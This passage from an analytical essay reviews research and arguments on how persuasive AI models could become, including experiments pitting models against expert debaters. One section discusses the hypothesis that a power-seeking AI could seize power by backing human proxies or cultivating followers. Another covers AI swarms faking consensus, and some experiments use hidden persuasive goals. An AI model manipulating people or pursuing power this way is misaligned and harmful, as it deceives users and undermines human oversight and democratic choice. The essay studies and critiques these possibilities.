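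The bottom row shows that the persuader's goal matters as much as the size of the advantage. A small advantage greatly improves the chances of a persuader who needs a majority. If every guard at ten doors has to give way, the persuader becomes six times as likely to succeed but still almost always fails. Small advantages are therefore much more worrying in elections, markets and committees than in a well-designed system of vetoes.

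The figure of 97 per cent depends on the decisions being independent, which they hardly ever are, because people read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Suppose that half the time the public mood favours the persuader and each listener has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, while the other half of the time a scandal has made everyone wary and the chance is 40 per cent. The average is still 60 per cent, but the persuader wins a majority almost always in the first case and about 2 per cent of the time in the second, so its overall chance is only about 51 per cent. One journalist who compares what the model told different voters could do more damage to the plan than a thousand people who each refuse to be persuaded.

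Rivals can also cancel a persuader's advantage. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on LessWrong, describes a small experiment on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. The author opened a bet on whether other users could persuade the author to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". Whenever the "yes" side pushed harder, so did those who had bet on "no". The author concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that pressure in one direction provokes pressure in the other. The "yes" side won anyway, with the help of about $4,000 in donations to charity and one user's story about a side bet with his son. The donations were closer to bribery than to persuasion, and the experiment tested only one person, who had invited everyone to try. But the general point is sound. If both sides of an election have equally good models,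 each listener is again equally likely to choose either side.

The gains described so far are small and spread over many people, but gains might also build up within one person who hears the same message repeatedly. To test something close to this, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot, let registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a third did the same but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

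Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that is about 1 percentage point for stealth and 21 for the open conversation. The stealth effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in it. The third of users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had about 1.9 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

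This is the best evidence against the idea that small nudges add up, at least when they are as small as these. The chatbot had few openings to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the stealth group never heard about it, although the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and added features to the site to encourage it. People were therefore exposed to very little persuasion, and the experiment is weak evidence about a companion that talks with someone for an hour every night about things they care about. It does suggest that a persuader would have to give up subtlety to get the larger effect.

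### Reaching a whole community at once

Links between people make a persuader's results less predictable but can also make its effect larger. Someone who adopts a new opinion usually has friends who find it odd, and drifts back to the old one. If the persuader has been talking to the friends as well, that resistance disappears. A slightly better persuader could then have a much larger effect on a community than on any of its members alone.

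A simple model shows how. Suppose the persuader moves an isolated listener by 3 points on the 0 to 100 scale, and people also pick up two-thirds of the average change among their friends. If the friends have not changed, the listener moves 3 points. If the persuader reaches everyone, the change x must satisfy

x = 3 + (2/3)x, so x = 9.

The same conversations have three times the effect. If the persuader reaches only half the community, the people it talks to move 6 points and the rest move 3. The two-thirds figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real fraction for AI persuasion. But most experiments would miss this indirect effect, because they recruit strangers whose friends have not taken part.

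A persuader that could fake a target's friends might not need to change the real friends' minds. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of cooperating AI agents could infiltrate online communities and fabricate consensus by imitating how people behave there. To the target, this would feel like learning what everyone else thinks. As a commenter on the Manifold experiment pointed out, peer pressure of this kind is the reverse of thermostatic. It often escalates, for example from one person offering a drink to the whole group chanting.

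However, the multiplier applies to true information as well as false. If a few members learn that half of the regulars on their forum are machines, that news will spread through the same friendships. A community whose members know each other in person is also much harder to fill with fakes.

### Gaining power through other people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI that wanted power could pick human proxies and help them take over a country, since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power with human abilities. The argument is a reply to a friend who held that there is something like an efficient market for power, where any new way to gain influence soon provokes resistance. The essay presents the proxy route as a lower bound, on the expectation that a superintelligence would have faster ones.

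An AI that cannot be charismatic in person can also advise someone who is, which helps because the effect of words depends on the speaker. One commenter on the essay noted that the same sentence works differently when it comes from a big, frightening man, a small child or a machine.

The essay then answers the objections. Dictators worked under political constraints, but Stalin still got an atomic bomb built, and that much control over a country would be enough for an AI that wanted the industry to replace its human helpers. Dictators were also lucky, but luck cannot be the whole explanation, because conscious plans to seize a state are far more common among people who have done it than among people in general. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their aims years in advance. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait too. It could also rely less on luck by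 backing many proxies and then concentrating on those who make progress.

The point about ambition is weaker than it looks, because we remember the ambitious people who won. If one person in 10,000 seriously wanted to be dictator, a country of 50 million would have 5,000 candidates. If a crisis were certain to put one of them in power, each would have a 1 in 5,000 chance. An AI that backed ten of them at random would have a 1 in 500 chance of backing the winner. To raise that to 1 in 10, it would have to make each of the ten fifty times more likely to win, which is much more than a slight edge.

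The AI has a better chance if it concentrates on promising candidates. If it waits until only twenty serious contenders remain and then wins the confidence of five, it has a one in four chance of having the winner's confidence, even if it improves nobody's odds. But people that close to power already have advisers and good reason to suspect new ones. The AI would then also have to keep its influence over the winner, and many people who helped dictators to power lost theirs.

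Followers might be easier to find than leaders. Religions have gained most of their members through births, conquest and official adoption, since adults who already believe something else are hard to convert. But according to the essay, an AI would probably have an easier time than a human cult leader, because it is easier to persuade people to follow a god that answers prayers. The essay also cites people who developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots and damaged their lives as a result. The Manifold experimenter disagrees, because such cases are fairly rare and triggering psychosis in someone prone to it is different from persuading them. Both can be right, since a movement could recruit from a small vulnerable minority, but people in the middle of a breakdown would be unreliable agents for a plan that needs discipline.

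### Whether societies adapt

The friend's objection applies to the whole case for ordinary gains. People who feel pushed begin to resist on their own, whereas a software flaw stays open until somebody patches it. If ordinary persuasion is understandable, people can also learn to recognise it, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with an opaque method.

Experiments show that people can quickly become more resistant to persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Among those who saw no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone had already guessed. But when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, support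 rose by only 6.3 points.

Warnings sometimes work less well than that. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, people who were told that the AI would try to persuade them still lowered their belief by about 9 points, which was not detectably less than without the warning. The British warning may have had more effect because participants learned of a plan to deceive them, not just to change their minds. A good part of the persuasive effect survived the warning in both experiments, which matters for Barnes's highly competent persuader because its listeners know from the start that it may be lying.

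Defenders of the view reply that societies have always resisted people who wanted power, yet revolutions still happened, often in times of crisis when ordinary resistance had broken down. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that AI itself will cause such strain, for example through unemployment. People also take time to adapt, and a model can change its approach faster than they can learn to recognise the last one. The disclosure experiment also supports this side, because the stated purpose put people on their guard, and a manipulator will not volunteer its purpose.

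How well a society adapts may depend on who gets the tools first. A commenter on the essay suggested that if everyone had a persuasive AI, many more people would compete for influence and power might become more evenly spread. If only a few organisations controlled the best models, power could become more concentrated. Barnes thinks the order of events also matters. People who already rely on truthful assistants to filter what they read would have some protection when powerful persuaders arrive. But if the persuaders come first, whoever controls them could take control of any later effort to certify which systems are truthful.

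Adaptation could also do harm. Barnes worries that people who fear manipulation will make sure that they and their children hear only from sources that share their beliefs. That would be an effective defence against hostile persuaders, but it would shut out people with good arguments just as effectively.

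## The case that persuasion has a low ceiling

The two camps described so far agree that a model could be much more persuasive than the best human persuaders, but disagree about how. Sceptics deny that it could. Most of them accept that a model could match the best people or slightly surpass them, but they expect the gains to run out soon afterwards because they think the main limit on persuasion is the listener rather than the speaker's skill.

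### Why people should be hard to exploit

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is the best-known defender of this view. He argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are good at working out whom to trust and that attempts to persuade whole populations mostly fail.

His main reason is evolutionary, and he set it out in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it on average. If listeners regularly lost out, they would evolve to stop listening, as animals in dark caves lose their sight.

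Some invented numbers show what this implies. Suppose honest advice is worth 1 to a listener, a successful con costs 10, and a fraction q of all messages are cons. Someone who believes everything comes out ahead only if

(1 − q) × 1 > q × 10,

which means that fewer than one message in eleven can be a con. If cons are any more common, that person would do better to ignore everybody. But someone who sees through nine cons in ten loses only q × 10 × 0.1 = q, and can profit from listening even when almost half of all messages are cons. Mercier calls this combination "open vigilance", since people can afford to be open only because they check. He thinks our ancestors started out suspicious, like chimpanzees, which generally ignore a person who points to where something is, and became more open as they got better at checking.

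People check what they are told in fairly simple ways. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and if it clashes they tend to reject it unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. Trust depends on how likely the speaker is to know and whether they have a reason to lie. When people guess the length of the Nile and then see a stranger's guess, they move their own guess about a third of the way towards it. According to Mercier, tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds rather than becoming easier to persuade. During the Korean War, captors starved, beat and exhausted prisoners while making them read Mao, and converted almost nobody.

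The argument has a gap, because listening only has to be beneficial on average for evolution to favour it. In the example above, if a fifth of messages are cons, the careful listener falls for one message in fifty but still benefits overall. So the argument supports a limit on how often people were exploited in the past, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit on how badly an unusually good persuader could exploit them now. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, compared the problem to diet. Our ancestors' tastes led them to healthy food, but those tastes did not evolve to cope with nacho-cheese crisps designed by food scientists.

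Mercier replied that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10 per cent, and that people's mistakes about information are also smaller than one might fear. Most people who believe something false have heard the truth and rejected it, so their problem is too much suspicion. But a 10 per cent error in calories is enough to make a population fat. A language model also removes some of the cues people rely on. A long, careful reply is evidence of effort when a person writes it, but a model can produce one for anybody at almost no cost.

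The argument is also mainly about speakers whom the listener has no reason to trust. The assistant Barnes described really is competent, and its users can't easily see whose interests it serves, so open vigilance would do little to stop them deferring to it.

Mercier's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs is more useful to the sceptics. People act on intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a desk in front of them, but they can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently without doing much about them. For example, an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear, while someone who believes that an all-powerful agency murders its critics may happily hold a conference about it. A chatbot that moves someone nine points on a policy question may have changed only a reflective belief, which people guard less carefully because being wrong has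 few consequences for them.

### What campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and found that contact from American campaigns had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

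Kalla and Broockman found two rare cases in which campaign contact persuaded voters. Contact long before election day had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The labour group Working America found such voters by running early experiments to see who responded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition.

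That gain came from choosing whom to talk to, which fits the sceptics' claim that a persuader's success depends largely on the audience. It also supports the case for ordinary gains, because machines should be good at finding the right audience in a mass of data.

The average effect of zero is strong evidence about ordinary campaigning in general elections, where most voters know which party they prefer and have heard both sides for months. It is weaker evidence about the most that talk could achieve, because the canvassers were not the best persuaders alive and had little time with each voter.

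Mercier expects AI to run into the same shortage of time and attention. He agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that AI persuasion would peak not far above the level of the most charismatic humans. An AI might write a more persuasive book than any human author, but hardly anyone would read it, and those who did would probably have strong views already. He allowed that personalisation could help, since the philosopher Peter Singer would presumably convince more readers if he could answer each one's objections. But a message that appeals to only one person is hard to pass on to friends, and much persuasion spreads that way. Mercier also said he knew little about language models.

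People now choose to spend time talking to chatbots, which weakens part of this argument, but their attention is still limited. Even when users talked freely for eight weeks with a chatbot built by Velez and colleagues, it seldom had a chance to argue its position.

### Is persuasion like chess?

Sceptics in online debates about AI also often argue that skill matters much less in persuasion than in chess, because the results of persuasion depend heavily on luck and circumstances and because people resist it. On this view, skill makes very little difference in noughts and crosses, more in medicine and law, and so much in chess and mathematics that a tiny group dominates everyone else.

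When few people are open to persuasion, a large difference in skill may make only a small difference to the result. In an invented electorate of 100 voters, 45 will vote yes and 45 will vote no whatever anyone tells them, and ten are open to persuasion. An average persuader for yes wins five of the ten and ends with 50 votes. A perfect persuader wins all ten and ends with 55, and more intelligence cannot add another. But those five extra votes turn a tie into a win, so a low ceiling on what each conversation can achieve does not imply a low ceiling on power.

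Sceptics cite historical evidence that great persuaders seldom repeat their success somewhere new. Famous politicians usually rose once or twice, in circumstances that suited them. Steve Jobs could make people want computers and phones, but his talent had no large effects outside his business. Rasputin's hold over the Russian royal family depended on the tsarina's isolation and the family's belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son. Other people at court saw what was happening and murdered him. The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected behavioural science to make control over whole populations common, but the science proved too hard. That failure is also evidence against the hope that psychology will soon make an advance comparable to modern physics, but only weak evidence, because Skinner lacked today's data and computers.

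The relevant difference between persuasion and chess is that a listener can say "I'd rather not discuss it" and leave, while a chess player has to make a move. Resistance, one of the reasons offered for the low ceiling, can't be what separates them, because a chess opponent resists as hard as possible and the best players still win almost every time.

Some critics accept the argument for mass persuasion, where one message has to suit everybody, but think a persuader could do far better with individuals. People leave a great deal of information about themselves online, and their preferences are often inconsistent. Someone who prefers a holiday in Spain to one in Italy, Italy to Greece, and Greece to Spain would pay a little for each swap and end up back where they began. A persuader who could see such inconsistencies might exploit them, though the person would probably notice that they had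 paid to end up with the same holiday.

Others think nearly the reverse. They argue that strong persuasion of particular individuals is unreliable, because cult leaders and con artists succeed with some people and fail with most. They think mass persuasion is powerful because the people it reaches then persuade and police each other. They add that a model could combine the two by talking separately to many members of a community, which is the multiplier effect described earlier.

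Lyndon Johnson is a good counterexample to the claim about history. He was famous for winning over colleagues one at a time, and Robert Caro makes a strong case in his biography that Johnson had extraordinary political talent. But Johnson's office also let him offer favours and make threats, so his record doesn't show how much he could have done by talking alone.

### What a few words can do

The economist Bryan Caplan states the sceptical view bluntly. He is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way."

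A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, so there is no shortage of possible messages. Caplan claims that none of them would work, which is very plausible. This would rule out something close to arbitrary control, which few people expect anyway. People who believe in much stronger persuasion complain that sceptics often refute the claim that such control is possible and then treat milder claims as refuted too. A companion that talks to someone every evening for a year can use far more than ten words to request something much smaller than a life.

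A more general argument is that intelligence can't always make up for having few ways to act. A chess program far better than any human could lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and an AI that can only send text lacks most of the ways people influence each other. A car salesperson can offer a test drive, and an employer can offer a salary. Someone who ignores their mother may find her sad the next time they visit, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can close the laptop without any similar consequence.

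The AI may also lack information about the person. Two computers can show the same picture on their screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. Similarly, two people can give the same answers in a conversation for different reasons. Suppose the words that would change someone's mind depend on 40 independent yes-or-no facts about them, and the conversation reveals only 20. About a million combinations remain (2²⁰), so even a perfect reasoner would have about a one in a million chance of choosing the right words on the first try.

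This calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated and that a message fails unless it fits all of them. But facts about people are related, so a model can guess many of them from a few. Most familiar persuasion also works partly even when it fits badly. A good argument for a pension reform, for example, may persuade both a plumber and a teacher. Missing information is therefore a serious problem for an opaque strategy that works only in one exact form, but a modest one for gains from familiar kinds of persuasion.

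Sceptics also point out that prisons work reasonably well, although prisoners have years to talk to their guards. This is a better test than the AI-box games in one respect, since real guards have jobs to lose. But prisoners have only human ability, and prisons rely on locks, colleagues and records as well as a guard's refusal. Their success is therefore better evidence for the value of such safeguards than for a limit on persuasion.

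### Bigger models and single messages

Sceptics got their first detailed measurement of a possible ceiling from a 2024 experiment, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 24 models to see whether larger ones write more persuasive messages. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training and the usual measure of a model's size. The researchers used the same 10,000 examples to train all 22 to follow instructions, so that differences in later training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best commercial models.

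Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, for a total of 720. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a human-written message or nothing, and then measured how much they agreed with the policy.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. In the pre-planned analysis, each tenfold increase in model size added about 2.9 points. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than messages written by people, and a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus.

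A logarithm keeps rising for ever, if slowly, so the planned analysis did not imply a ceiling. The team then tried other curves, and the best fit was a log-logistic one. Its general form is

effect = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/N)ᵇ),

where N is the model's size, L and U are the lowest and highest possible effects, m is the size at which the effect is halfway between them, and b sets how steeply it rises. As N grows, the effect approaches U and stops. On this curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion, and one with 30 trillion would gain 1.25. The researchers put the ceiling at about 12 points.

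The choice of curve matters a good deal, because a power law fitted to the same data predicts that larger models could gain as much as 5 points. The evidence for the log-logistic curve over the alternatives is moderate. It beat the planned logarithmic curve by about 9 units on the AIC, a standard score for comparing curves, which counts as a substantial difference. Its lead was only about 1.5 units on the BIC, another standard score that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

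The team also found a mundane reason why larger models might have been more persuasive. They scored each message for correct English, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Larger models scored higher, and once the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive by improving them. But the researchers did not randomly assign the scores, so something else that grows with size could explain the pattern.

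The study tested static messages, which readers could not question or answer. The models had not been trained to persuade and had no information about the reader. The messages were also only 200 words long, so the curve may flatten because a short message can hold only so much, whoever writes it. The figure of 12 points therefore does not establish a general limit on AI persuasion.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages designed to make people think harder were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. But the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), which summarises larger experiments on conversation by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that post-training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge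 commercial ones. The flat curve for model size therefore does not show how far better training could raise persuasion.

### What beating the experts settles

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models beat debaters and fundraisers in short text chats, so the ceiling on persuasion in that setting is above the expert level. The result also counts against the strongest form of the comparison with chess, which holds that circumstances matter so much in persuasion that skill above a low standard makes no visible difference.

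The experiment does not refute Mercier, who expected AI to stop not far above the most persuasive people but gave no figure for "far". It also does not show that people can be persuaded to do anything at all. The listeners had agreed to take part and had little reason to resist changing the opinions in question, and giving away part of a £1 bonus cost them very little. Caplan's claim is about actions that go against everything a person wants, and the experiment tested nothing close to that.

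The two sides would learn more from an experiment that asked people to give away £1, £100 or £1,000 of their own money after talking to a model or a human expert. Sceptics should expect the persuasive effects of both to shrink towards zero as the sum rises, and the model's lead over the experts to shrink too. If the model could still persuade people to give away £1,000 when the experts could not, the ceiling would be much higher than sceptics think.

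## What makes current models more persuasive than expert humans

Language models are more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, probably in large part because they supply several times as many facts per conversation. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of British experiments. In the earlier set, researchers varied how they trained and instructed models to see what made them more persuasive. In the later set, they tested models against skilled people, then removed some of the models' advantages.

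### Training and instructing models to persuade

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Each model argued for one of 707 political positions, and the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

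The researchers tried two kinds of post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

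Choosing replies in this way added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models, which averaged 7.3 points without it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. The study's headline figure, a gain of up to 51 per cent from post-training, apparently comes from this rise. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

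The developers' own post-training also made a large difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

The team also gave each model one of eight instructions. The plainest was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others told the model to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, which political campaigners call deep canvassing. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. They may work better for people than for a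 machine, because listeners have reason to doubt a machine's sympathy.

### How much the facts explain

The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect across all the combinations of model, training and instruction, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

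The open models that gained most from the reward model also made more claims. So when researchers rewarded persuasion, the models became more persuasive at least partly by a means that anyone can name. But the extra claims can't easily account for the whole improvement, because choosing the best replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would be worth

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points,

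or about 15 per cent of the 2.3 points gained. The figure of 0.3 may be too low here, since a good reward model would pick the claims that matter most. Better wording could also have contributed, and so could something that nobody has identified.

People who expect opaque strategies could cite this gap as evidence, but the experiment gave such strategies little chance to appear, because the reward model only chose among drafts by a model that already wrote much as people do. Reinforcement learning would change the persuading model itself over many rounds and could lead it to argue in less familiar ways. These experiments did not test that, so they are only weak evidence about what such training would produce.

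The models' claims were often wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 per cent of all claims to be more accurate than not, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be the least accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. Choosing replies with the reward model also lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by about 5 points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

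Inaccurate claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model told to produce many facts soon runs out of accurate ones.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every advantage, the team used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose conditions should have made them most persuasive.

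| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all listeners (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on listeners who disagreed at first (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Fact-checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The 15.9 points are well above the ceiling of about 12 points that the earlier American study estimated for short written messages. The two studies used different issues and participants, but the comparison suggests that at least part of that ceiling was due to the message format. In a direct test, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model.

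Newer models may make even more claims without anyone designing them to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same persuasion prompt with a more recent model and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. They did not run the two models side by side, so the difference could have other causes.

### Models against human experts

If persuasion depends on supplying information quickly, models should beat even very good human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Listeners did not know whether they were chatting with a person or one of six leading models. Conversations in the first three experiments each covered one of ten British policy questions and lasted a median of 14 minutes.

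The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. The "selected laypeople" came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed to persuade strangers in a four-round tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the positions that everyone would argue for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

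| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 and about £8 in bonuses per conversation | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and prizes of up to £1,000 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
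| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 and about £8.50 in bonuses per conversation | Eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models led on all ten issues. Among listeners who first opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

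Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments. The best human score was 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9 in the same analysis. The method pulls individual scores towards the group average because each person held only a modest number of conversations. Without that adjustment, a few people seemed to beat the models, but fewer than chance alone would produce.

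Within each group, people's real ability seems to have varied very little, typically by less than a point. This is evidence against the argument that charisma, like sprinting, has outliers, at least in text chats with strangers. The best persuaders had similar ability even though listeners could have been persuaded further, as the models' higher scores show.

The set-up favoured the models in some ways. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, but a real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers. People also could not type while they waited for a reply, and the listeners were paid for their time. The debaters and canvassers were used to speaking aloud, and canvassers who were good at reading faces could not use that skill in a text chat.

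### What happened when models had to write like people

The team next tried to close the gap from both sides. To improve the humans, they invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The models still led by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before coaching, when each group is compared only with the AI conversations in its own experiment.

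The researchers limited the length and speed of the models' replies. Human debaters had written messages of about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the models without these limits wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the models' replies had to average 51 words, and each arrived after about 92 seconds.

Models do not keep to word limits very precisely, so the team reset the requested length every day. If p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, M the average length so far and E the target, the next day's requested length was

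(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If a model has averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment against a target of 51, the formula gives a new target of (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words for the second half. The final average is then 51 if the model meets the new target.

With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Listeners stayed for just as many exchanges as with the unrestricted models, so the drop was not caused by listeners leaving early. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings for the strength of the models' arguments and for how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as far as their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood.

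This is the strongest evidence that the models' advantage lies in how much text they can produce in a given time. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. A 92-second wait might weaken an argument by giving the listener time to think of objections, even if the reply contained just as many facts. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test long replies that arrive slowly and short ones that arrive at once.

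### Why more claims might persuade

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between models and people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. However, this is a correlation between averages, and persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways that affect persuasion.

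The number of claims does not seem to fully explain persuasiveness. The debaters' increase of 54 per cent, or 1.6 claims, took them from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The limited models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. The debaters were therefore at least as persuasive per claim as the models, perhaps because they chose better claims or seemed more human. When the researchers included the limited models in their analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models for the same number of claims, though that result was on the edge of statistical significance. These findings are consistent with the view that models are more persuasive because they make more claims, since there is no sign that they argue each point better than a champion debater.

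Nobody knows why extra claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, or that a longer list is more likely to include an argument the particular listener finds convincing. Alternatively, listeners may hardly weigh the claims and instead take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Suppose one convincing claim is enough to change a listener's mind, and each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being convincing. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

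| Claims in the conversation | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 37 | 85% |

In this example, the first few claims persuade more than later ones. The real data are similar. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from five claims to ten added about as much as going from 20 to 40. But the same pattern would appear if listeners were judging by the length of the list and each extra claim impressed them less, so the shape of the curve does not show whether the content of the claims or their number persuaded people.

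The conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts* offer some evidence that choosing the right facts matters more than presenting many of them. In one experiment, an AI that argued normally made about 26 claims per conversation and lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told it to be brief, it used half as many words and made about 18 claims, but the effect did not shrink. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it relied mostly on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and the effect dropped to 3.8 points.

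This result does not contradict the British ones. At 0.3 points per claim, losing eight or nine claims should reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, and the conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. The result does show that a model without facts loses much of its power to change this kind of belief.

The researchers told the British models to rely on facts because that instruction had worked best in the earlier experiments, which made it a sensible way to build a strong opponent for the debaters. The results therefore show that large numbers of facts are enough to beat experts in this setting. They do not show whether facts are the strongest method available, or which methods a model would settle on if it could find its own.

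### Does it help to sound certain?

Models might also persuade by sounding more certain than people do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this in an online quiz. Players earned money for correct answers to two-option questions. A persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

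Players followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7 against 35.4 per cent. Players whom Claude was misleading got 55 per cent of questions right, compared with 70 per cent for players who answered alone. In a later experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than people overall, but it was when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is less reliable because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

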